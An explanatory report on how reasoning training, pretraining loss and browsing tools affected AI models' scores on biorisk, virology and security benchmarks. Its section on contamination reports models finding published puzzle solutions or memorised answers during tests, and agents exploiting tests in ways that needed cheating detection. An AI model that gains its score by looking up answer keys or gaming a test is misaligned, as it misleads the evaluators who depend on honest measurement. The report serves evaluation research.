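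Reasoning models did better than ordinary models when they had to write out an answer. The clearest case is BioLP-Bench, where the small model o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest, by about nine points, four times the standard error of the difference. The test's 800 questions come from only 11 lab protocols, so many overlap, but the gap would still be more than two standard errors if they were equivalent to only a third as many independent questions.

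The advantage of reasoning models is less certain on OpenAI's 108 questions about published protocols, which the company considers more varied and better verified. o1 beat GPT-4.5 by six percentage points, which is six or seven questions. Before safety training, o3-mini scored 18%, the same as GPT-4.5.

Reasoning models also did better on the long questions about biological threats. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% on all five stages, while GPT-4.5 did so on only three. However, o1-preview graded the answers, and as a reasoning model it might have given higher scores to answers written like its own, even though OpenAI had checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. OpenAI also thought the test was close to saturation.

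### The virology scores worked through

Virology is the only test for which OpenAI gave numbers for all three of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, so we can use it to estimate how much of the difference between their scores could be luck. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For o1, p is 0.59 and n is 350, which gives 2.6 points, and the errors for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are almost identical. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 3.7 points, so a 95% interval extends about seven points either way.

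| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 over GPT-4o | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o | 15 | 8 to 22 |
| o1 over GPT-4.5 | 3 | −4 to 10 |

Both gains over GPT-4o are too large to be chance, but o1's lead over GPT-4.5, about ten questions, could easily be. The formula treats the models as if they had answered different questions. They all answered the same ones, so the true intervals are probably somewhat narrower.

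Scores also vary between runs. SecureBio ran its VCT ten times on each model, and the standard deviation was 0.9 points for o3 and 1.7 for gpt-5-thinking. The two averages therefore have standard errors of 0.3 and 0.5, so the 0.6-point gap between them is about one standard error of the difference.

OpenAI calculates its published confidence intervals by resampling a model's attempts at each question and treating the questions as fixed. The intervals therefore cover variation between runs but not the larger variation from which questions happen to be on the test. OpenAI warns that this can make them too narrow.

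### What the larger pretraining run added

GPT-4.5 learned more facts than its predecessor, GPT-4o. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, GPT-4.5 scored 78%, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1. Factual knowledge seems to have helped more with virology troubleshooting, where a model needs to recognise an obscure cause of failure, than with written answers about protocols.

The comparison is an imperfect test of scale. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 partly with new methods that use data from smaller models, and those methods may account for some of the gain. It also removed a narrow set of weapons proliferation material from the pretraining data, which may have lowered scores on the most hazardous questions, though probably not on ordinary lab troubleshooting.

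The larger problem is that there is no published score for a model with both GPT-4.5's pretraining and o1's reasoning training. In such a model, the virology gains of 15 and 18 points might nearly add up, which would mean that each kind of training made its own contribution. They might instead mostly overlap, if both kinds of training help with the same questions, and then a developer could have reached about the same score by either route.

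Results from small reasoning models suggest that reasoning training and larger pretraining runs produce some of the same gains. On virology questions, o3-mini scored within three points of GPT-4.5, so reasoning training gave a small, cheap model most of the ability that a large model got from a very large pretraining run. Reasoning training does not appear to make up for the facts that a small model lacks, however. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini scored 24% without web access, while the ordinary GPT-4o scored 44%. The virology questions probably depend less on such facts than SimpleQA does.

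### Pairs closer to a controlled experiment

The two GPT-5 models would have been a good pair to compare, but OpenAI's commentary gives no biology results for gpt-5-main. The nearest comparison is SimpleQA, where gpt-5-thinking scored 55% and gpt-5-main scored 46%. The gap between o3 and GPT-4o was almost the same, at 54% and 44%. Reasoning may help a model recall a fact by letting it try several candidates and reject the implausible ones, but a larger or newer base model would produce the same result.

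DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its ordinary model V3, so comparing the two is much closer to a controlled experiment than comparing any pair of models that OpenAI sells. However, Ho and Berg found that DeepSeek had not published any biorisk evaluations by June 2025. Neither had xAI, so when Grok 4 came out that summer, the company had published no score for Grok 3 to compare it with. SecureBio's virology score for Grok 4 does not show how much it improved on Grok 3.

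Some companies sell one model with reasoning switched on or off. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a Thinking configuration and a Non-Thinking one that responds directly. Claude's extended thinking mode works similarly, but the scores Anthropic compared with its thresholds for Claude Opus 4 do not separate the modes. Even separate scores would show only the effect of the extra compute, not that of reinforcement learning.

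OpenAI's fast models give a later and rougher comparison. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of them that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored above the expert baseline on virology. On practical know-how, it scored just above the 80% mark if refusals count as correct. But on written questions about errors in unpublished lab protocols, it scored below both the other models OpenAI compared and the expert mark of 36.4%. This is roughly the pattern of early 2025, when written answers showed a gap that multiple-choice tests did not.

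However, GPT-5.5 Instant is not an ordinary model like GPT-4o. OpenAI releases it at a low reasoning effort but can run it at a very high one, so it has almost certainly had some reasoning training. Within a year, OpenAI's quick models had partly gained the abilities that the company linked to its slow, deliberate models in 2025.

### Models and virologists on one test

VCT allows a comparison across companies. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed its 322 questions, many of which include images, with 57 expert virologists. The experts drew on problems from their own experiments and tried to write questions that a web search would not easily answer. To set the human baseline, each expert answered only questions in their own specialism that they had not helped to write or review. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives the share of experts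 that each of five models outscored.

| Model | Type | Experts outscored | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 53% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary | 67% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 75% | – |
| o1 | Reasoning | 89% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Optional reasoning | – | 39.7% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 95% | 42.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning | – | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | Reasoning | 100% | 52.0% |

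Among models with a percentile score, every reasoning model outscored every ordinary one. The size of the gap depends heavily on the ordinary model used for comparison, since o1 scored 36 percentile points above GPT-4o but only 14 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from some mixture of pretraining, data and fine-tuning at two different companies. Using GPT-4o to represent all ordinary models therefore overstates the effect of reasoning training. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet may understate it, if Anthropic had already used some reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

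The percentiles are rough because each expert answered only a small part of the test, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could move someone far up or down the ranking. They also compress differences at the top. For example, from o3 to GPT-5.5 the percentile rises by five points while the score rises by ten.

### What else changed between the models

The reasoning models in these comparisons usually came out later than the ordinary models, so they had often trained on more recent text. That text could include new virology papers and, for the public tests, discussion of the questions. OpenAI warned of that risk for its questions on published protocols, which it adapted from a public set. VCT and the practical know-how questions are less exposed to it because nobody has published them in full.

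Testers had also learned to get better results from reasoning models. METR tested an early version of GPT-4.5 on software tasks in a scaffold it had optimised for o1, and OpenAI ran long agentic tasks in a harness written for o1. Neither was a biology test, and multiple-choice questions need little scaffolding. But wherever prompts and settings matter, testing an ordinary model in a setup tuned for reasoning models would lower its scores, and part of the apparent benefit of reasoning would then come from the setup.

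Saturated tests hide any advantage that reasoning models have. Ho and Berg found that models had largely saturated two of the three most common public tests in AI companies' biorisk evaluations, with VCT the exception. A test's format can also hide differences. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on the multiple-choice version of the published-protocol questions, where experts averaged 79%. When OpenAI required written answers to questions from the same source, o3 without browsing scored below the experts' median of 42%.

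### The general account applied to biology

In the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues made a stronger case for reasoning in the introduction than in the chapter on capabilities. In the introduction, they wrote that reasoning training and methods applied at the time of use, rather than larger models, had "primarily driven" recent advances. In the chapter, they credited these methods with a "significant part" of the gains and added that pretraining remained important. They defined such methods broadly, to include longer chains of reasoning, better prompting, taking the majority answer from several attempts, and scaffolds.

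Outside biology, the evidence cited includes gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a rise in scores from about 40% to over 60% in less than a year on a set of real software problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in more than 100 fields, the best score rose from under 5% in early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. The passage on biological risk cites the virology results against human experts but does not compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, so applying the general claim to biology is an extrapolation. The passage also describes the evidence on biological weapons as limited and contested.

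The extrapolation is right about the direction, since reasoning models did better than GPT-4o on virology and better than GPT-4.5 on at least one large test of written troubleshooting. Its comparison with larger models is much less secure, because GPT-4.5 gained nearly as much on virology from scale as o1 did from reasoning. The planning trial for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 adds to the doubt, since both models had reasoning training and Opus 4, which is probably the larger, gave novices far more help.

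Reasoning training probably gave developers more for their money, because o3-mini came close to GPT-4.5 on virology and beat it on BioLP-Bench while being far cheaper to run. The public biology scores do not clearly show which kind of training added more points.

The dates also fit the general account poorly. Bengio and colleagues were describing progress since January 2025, but o1 had come out the month before. OpenAI's best model at that point, o1, outscored 89% of virologists. In April 2025, o3 outscored 95%, and in August gpt-5-thinking did no better than o3 on VCT. Most of the large gain from reasoning on these question sets therefore came before the period the update covers, and before either company applied its stronger protections. The next large rise in OpenAI's VCT scores, to 52.0%, came with GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI has not published how much of that rise came from a better base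 model and how much from further reinforcement learning.

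## Pretraining loss and overall capability

Until late 2026, outsiders could not tell how much of a model's biology score came from a better base model and how much from later training, because companies published almost nothing about their base models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic released its own figures on 4 December. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, although o3 scored about 20 points higher on an index of overall capability. Better pretraining therefore explains very little of OpenAI's progress between those two models, at least in the subjects the index covers.

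### What the loss figure measures

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To measure loss, a developer runs a base model on text it has never seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the calculation, which averages the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

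loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln(pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before any reinforcement learning. The model has no tools and generates no text during the measurement, so it cannot improve its result by reasoning for longer or trying again. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's remark that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Two products with the same base model therefore have the same pretraining loss, even if one received much more training afterward.

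A lower loss shows that pretraining went better, but not that the run was larger, since cleaner data and better algorithms also reduce loss. This difference now matters for regulation because the main California and New York laws on frontier AI begin to apply at 10²⁶ computing operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that each.

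### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. Public benchmarks are less suitable because their questions, or close variants of them, often appear in the huge amounts of internet text used to train models, as Weights & Biases explained in an article about GPT-4.5.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss takes about two months to fall by the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

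The slower line averages over a very uneven period. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but two years later the base model of o3 was still at 0.902. Nearly all of the improvement before 2026 had happened by the time GPT-4 came out. The main exception was GPT-4.5, at 0.876.

Part of that flat stretch may be an artefact of OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the concern that the figures are not corrected for this change. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would show a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would hide a real improvement of about 0.05. Ord also suspected that the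 shape of the curve was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its set of unseen code is small. The change does not affect comparisons between GPT-4o and later models, because OpenAI kept the new tokenizer for o1, o3 and GPT-4.5.

### GPT-4o and o3

The ECI, Epoch AI's index of overall capability, gives each model a single number, like a chess rating. Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how quickly scores on it rise as models improve, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. It fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

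Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report his figures. The table lists these figures beside Epoch AI's published scores.

| Model | Released | Base-model loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
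| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

The two versions of the index differ by up to two points but rank the models in the same order. Small differences mean little in either version. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, Anthropic's scores for older models shifted slightly when it cut the number of tests from 25 to 11.

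GPT-4.5 provides a rough estimate of how much the small drop in loss from GPT-4o to o3 raised o3's score. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version. At that rate, o3's 0.002 improvement in loss would account for about 0.7 points, or 3% of its 22-point gain. The relationship is probably not linear, and OpenAI also changed some of its fine-tuning for GPT-4.5, but no reasonable adjustment would bring pretraining's share of the gain near half.

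The matching losses of GPT-4o and o1 also support the common assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model, although two different base models could have the same loss by chance. There is no such uncertainty about DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which share a base model. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. That is likely, but the loss figures alone cannot establish it, because they only separate pretraining from everything after it, which also includes fine-tuning and the extra compute that a reasoning model uses on each answer. Most of that extra compute would have been of little use without reinforcement learning, so their effects are hard to separate.

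OpenAI has not published a score for a 2025 reasoning model built on GPT-4.5's base. The nearest substitute is GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, which had a similar loss to GPT-4.5 according to Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on Epoch AI's index, 21 points more than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI had spent another year improving its reinforcement learning by then, so reasoning training would probably have produced a smaller gain in early 2025.

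The small steps that led up to OpenAI's designation of ChatGPT agent probably came mostly from later training and tools rather than from better base models. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low in biology less than a year before the agent's launch. The agent's model belonged to the same family as o3, whose base model was only slightly better at predicting code than GPT-4o's.

### Does later training add ability or release it?

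OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers pretraining more fundamental than this comparison suggests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the other techniques are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. In his view, o3 made better use of what the base model had already learned, so loss measures the more basic kind of progress. Raschka similarly thinks that pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the scaffold lets the model apply it.

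If later training only brings out capabilities that pretraining already created, gains at a fixed pretraining loss should eventually run out. They had not run out by the end of 2025. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, yet GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4. A limit may still exist. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it unclear how far later training depends on better base models, and think it plausible that current base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

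A safety test gives the same result whether reinforcement learning created an ability in o3 or made an existing one usable, because a novice with o3 has access to the ability either way. The difference matters more for prediction. If pretraining limits what later training can bring out, monitoring base models would give early warning of those capabilities.

### Anthropic's curve and the position of Opus 4

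Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits, defined partly by loss, and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a basis for a limit, including that it does not change with reinforcement learning. Kaplan wrote that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper ...". A limit at 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

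Kaplan's other two objections concern incentives. A company could make its loss look worse, for instance by changing the last phase of pretraining, and lose almost no business, because customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers less safe. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it competes with OpenAI. But the loss figures are OpenAI's own, and Pachocki himself had listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the idea.

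Kaplan also published the losses of Anthropic's models. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shape of the curve is comparable with OpenAI's. The first three Sonnet models in the table all had losses of about 0.279.

| Model | Released | Base-model loss | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
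| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 0.279 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 141.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | about 0.267 for the generation | 142.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 0.267 for the generation | 143.0 |

The gain of nearly 12 points between the first and third Sonnet models came with no real change in loss, as did o3's gain. About two thirds of that 12-point gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with extended thinking.

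The figure for the Claude 4 generation is an estimate. 机器之心 describes a recent fall of 0.012 in Anthropic's loss as almost equal to the fall from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and subtracting 0.012 from 0.279 gives about 0.267. The estimate does not show whether Opus 4, Sonnet 4 or both reached that level, but it suggests that Anthropic's base models improved around the time of the ASL-3 decision, after eight months without progress. The estimated improvement is about two thirds as large as that from Claude 1 to Claude 3 Opus.

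Better pretraining is thus a more plausible explanation for the jump at Opus 4 than for OpenAI's gains. If Opus 4 accounted for most of the fall in loss, that would be consistent with the planning trial, in which novices using Opus 4 did much better than those using Sonnet 4. But Opus 4 scored about the same as Sonnet 3.7 on virology knowledge, and a base model that predicts text better should usually know more. Anthropic also gave the new models further reinforcement learning, so the fall in loss does not show how much of the jump came from pretraining.

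The index, an average of general benchmarks, does not explain why Opus 4 gave novices much more uplift in the planning trial than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Opus 4 scored only 1.2 points higher on the index, well within the margin of error.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months.

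Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. On the public index, Epoch AI puts the frontier's growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The jump is visible in December 2024, when o1 scored 7.5 points more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, then the best non-reasoning model. At 6 points a year, non-reasoning models would have needed about 15 months to gain that much.

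Epoch AI did not attribute the acceleration to reinforcement learning alone. Within a few months, developers had also begun to use more compute on each answer, and models had started writing out their reasoning before answering. Several other accelerating curves also fitted each measure well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The three measures are not fully independent, because the general and mathematics indices share some benchmarks.

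The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning depend on how closely a test resembles the training, even within programming. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a moderate speed-up could easily have gone undetected.

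Faster pretraining gains cannot have caused the speed-up at OpenAI, because the company's loss was almost flat in 2024 and 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. When loss began to fall about seven times as fast in 2026, METR found that the index did not accelerate nearly as much, according to 机器之心. The benchmark gain from a given drop in loss is therefore unstable, which is another reason to treat the 3% estimate for o3 as rough.

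### Whether pretraining stalled

Raschka and Mowshowitz drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same OpenAI chart. Raschka took it as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become "boring" compared with reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

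Raschka and Mowshowitz are mostly answering different questions. GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could still lower its loss in early 2025 by scaling up, and the rapid falls in loss in 2026 show that pretraining had plenty of room left to improve, as Raschka says. But OpenAI did not use a base model as good as GPT-4.5's for o3, and Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI's most capable products gained little from pretraining in 2024 and 2025.

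Some commentators think OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining for about two years and failed. Their evidence is second-hand and comes partly from press leaks about troubled training runs. If they are right, the flat curve reflects one company's engineering problems, and 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to how much pretraining usually contributes. Cost may also have discouraged the use of larger base models, since reinforcement learning takes many attempts per problem, which is expensive with a very large model. A developer that could gain 14 points from reasoning training on an existing base model had little reason to wait for a better one.

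Anthropic's loss was also flat from June 2024 to February 2025, which makes a failure at OpenAI alone less likely. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the period may also have been unusual because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining. With Grok 4, reinforcement learning had almost reached the scale of pretraining. On that account, the faster progress was a one-time effect that brought the longer trend forward by less than a year.

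In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that predicts each reasoning model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the improvement came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov's interval for that share is 35% to 75%.

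This share is well below the nearly 100% for OpenAI between GPT-4o and o3. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-off jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. The developers of open models also kept improving their base models over this period. The release date also reflects every other change, including distillation and more compute per answer. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Still, it suggests that later training and pretraining contribute about equally after the initial jump.

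### Applying the index to biology

OpenAI measured its losses on code, and a base model could learn a great deal of virology without predicting code any better. Ivanov's result changed little whether he used code, web text or miscellaneous data, which is some evidence that code loss follows general ability. But these are broad categories, and the facts that matter for a biological threshold are a tiny part of each. A developer can also remove hazardous material from its pretraining data, as OpenAI did to a limited extent for GPT-4.5, and this would barely change the loss on code.

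Reasoning training also had a clearer lead over pretraining on Epoch AI's index than on OpenAI's virology questions. On the index, o1 gained 13.9 points over GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gained 8.8, and the 90% ranges for o1 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap. On the virology questions, the two models' gains were too close to tell apart. Epoch AI found acceleration mostly on programming and mathematics measures, where programs can check answers automatically, and it warned that the speed-up may be less general than its headline numbers suggest.

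Later virology scores also suggest that pretraining matters more in biology than the index implies. On the Virology Capabilities Test, gpt-5-thinking did no better than o3, although it came out four months later and scored about 3 points higher on the index. Both had base models with losses close to GPT-4o's. The next large rise, to 52.0%, came with GPT-5.5, after OpenAI's loss had started to fall again. Reinforcement learning had continued throughout, so a single rise cannot separate its effect from that of pretraining. GPT-5.2 would be the most informative model to compare on the same test, because it came out in December 2025, just before the base models improved. If it scored close to 52%, better base models could not explain the rise.

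## Biology and research tests with and without tools

Developers can test a finished model with and without its web browser, but they cannot remove its pretraining or reinforcement learning. OpenAI ran this comparison several times in 2025, and the browser usually added zero to seven percentage points on its biology tests. That gain is small considering that ChatGPT agent, the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology, was new mainly in its tools. The gain was small partly because the tests left little for a browser to find.

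### What browsing added

The most complete figures are in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, from February 2025.

| Test | Without browsing | With browsing | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 68% | 72% | 4 |
| Errors in published protocols, written answers | 27% | 28% | 1 |
| BioLP-Bench, protocol troubleshooting | – | – | 2 |
| Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | about 87% | 90% | 3 |
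| OpenAI interview questions, multiple choice | about 76% | 78% | 2 |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 68% | 68% | 0 |

Most of these gains could be due to chance. The published-protocol test has 108 questions, so one point is about one question. If the know-how test had 60 questions, as it did in 2026, four points is two or three questions. The gain on hazardous knowledge is less likely to be chance, because that test has 1,520 questions and the gap is about 2.6 times its standard error. But the questions are public, so the browser may have led the model to pages that discuss them.

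Later models showed the same pattern. In April 2025, OpenAI found that browsing added seven points to o3's score on a test of practical know-how and none to o4-mini's. In July, it reported "some uplift" from browsing on the same test for the generation of models that includes ChatGPT agent.

On SecureBio's 350 virology questions, the released version of deep research scored 55% with browsing, and a research version without the final safety training scored 62%. OpenAI thought browsing helped because the model could find useful background, though not the questions themselves, which were unpublished. Browsing cannot have helped much, because o1 had scored 59% without it.

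Browsing did not help ChatGPT agent to reproduce published research papers, even though, as OpenAI pointed out, the papers' own code was available online.

Browsing helps far more on questions with short factual answers. On SimpleQA, o3 scored 95.4% with browsing, while OpenAI reported 54% without it. That gain of about 41 points is roughly six times the largest gain from browsing that OpenAI reported on a biology test.

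The difference comes partly from how experts write biology tests. OpenAI's know-how questions target what people learn only by doing an experiment or by knowing the right researcher. Ho and Berg note that the experts who set the human baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access. Such tests measure what a model adds beyond a search engine, which is what both companies' biological thresholds are about. But they make browsing look less useful than it would be to someone planning a long project, who needs hundreds of ordinary facts and may not know what to search for.

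### When the model finds the answer

Browsing can also raise a model's score without improving its skill, because the model may look up the test's answers. Access to a test's answers, whether through training data or by looking them up, is called contamination. Keeping the questions out of the training data is not enough to prevent it when a model can browse.

OpenAI measured the effect of browsing on Capture the Flag challenges, security puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string. Many past puzzles have published solutions. OpenAI gave deep research 12 attempts at each puzzle, and browsing raised the share it solved from 55% to 91% at college level and from 47% to 70% at professional level. OpenAI then looked at single attempts and removed those in which the model had found hints or solutions online.

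| Puzzle level | Success per attempt, with browsing | After removing attempts with hints or solutions |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After this correction, the scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error. The correction is approximate because the model may have looked for help mainly on puzzles it could not solve, so removing those attempts would leave the easier ones. It may also have read hints for puzzles it would have solved anyway. Still, the browser's apparent benefit had come mainly from published solutions.

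A later OpenAI experiment also found little benefit from browsing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an open model on security puzzles. The model had a browser and a command line, but sites with solutions were blocked. It did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%.

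OpenAI first reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on errors in published biology protocols. This was the only score above the median expert's 42%, by about one question. In July OpenAI corrected the o3 score to a lower figure, which put every model below the expert median.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI blocks websites known to contain answers, uses a classifier to flag possible cheating, and reviews every flagged attempt by hand. A block list covers only the sites someone has thought to include, and it doesn't stop a model from using answers it memorised in training. Anthropic ran into both problems with Claude Opus 4, when it found that models had solved some of its computational biology tasks from memory or from the published literature instead of doing the analysis.

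Agents can also exploit tests in other ways. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated apparent cheating.

Whether a looked-up answer should count depends on what the tester wants to know. If a model finds the answer key to a test, its score doesn't measure the danger. If it finds a real laboratory fix in an obscure paper, a novice using the model could get the same help, so the score reflects a real ability of the product even if the model didn't work out the answer itself. Because OpenAI's virology questions are unpublished, they separate these two cases well. The cases are harder to separate in the published-protocol questions, where the useful information and the answers may be on the same page.

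### Where searching helped

SecureBio tested whether ChatGPT agent could answer questions that o3 could not. It chose hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and control questions, which o3 always got right. The agent answered the virology controls correctly but, like o3, failed the 15 hard virology questions. It outperformed o3 only on the ten literature-search questions described earlier, which came from World-Class Biology, a test of very rare expertise. The agent got four right, and o3 averaged 1.5.

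This is moderate evidence of a real improvement. If the agent had only o3's average chance of 15% on each question, it would get four or more right about 5% of the time. But o3's true rate may be somewhat higher than 15%, because SecureBio selected questions that o3 tended to fail, and some of those failures may have been due to chance. At a true rate of 20%, the agent would get four or more right about 12% of the time.

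The product change during testing cut the agent's searches short on 20 questions. The agent answered these after about 15 seconds of reasoning and scored below o3. This suggests that its advantage came from its long searches rather than a better underlying model, although the shorter reasoning probably lowered its scores as well.

The agent's results were mixed on tasks where it had to act. It scored perfectly in nearly every run of a task that involved writing code for a standard piece of DNA design. It partly succeeded on a second task, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. The third task was the installation described earlier, which failed. SecureBio judged that the agent had some qualitatively new abilities because of its skill at finding and combining sources, which OpenAI's question sets hardly tested.

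### Giving a model tools and training it to use them

ChatGPT agent had more tools than o3, and OpenAI had also trained it to use them. Turning off a browser does not undo that training, so the small gains from browsing do not measure everything OpenAI added.

Comparing products that can all browse gives a rough idea of how much other factors contribute. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information online, *GPT Agent Is Standing By* lists 68.9% for ChatGPT agent, 51.5% for deep research and 50% for o3. The agent's lead of 17 to 19 points came from better training, extra tools such as the command line, or both. More training does not help on every test. On SimpleQA, the agent scored four points lower than o3 with browsing, though OpenAI found that some of the agent's "errors" came from more thorough searches that exposed possible mistakes in the answer key.

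In the deep research results, training also made a much larger difference than the browser. Without browsing, OpenAI's deep research model solved 68% of the software problems, 20 points more than o1, and did nearly three times as well as o1 on the college-level security puzzles. Some of the 20-point gain came from the scaffold, the software around the model, which OpenAI improved between the two sets of software tests.

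An older experiment separates the effects of training from those of scaffolding more clearly. METR (2024) built agents on several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and ran them on a mixed set of fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's training after pretraining raised the agents' success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own changes to the agents' prompts and tools produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

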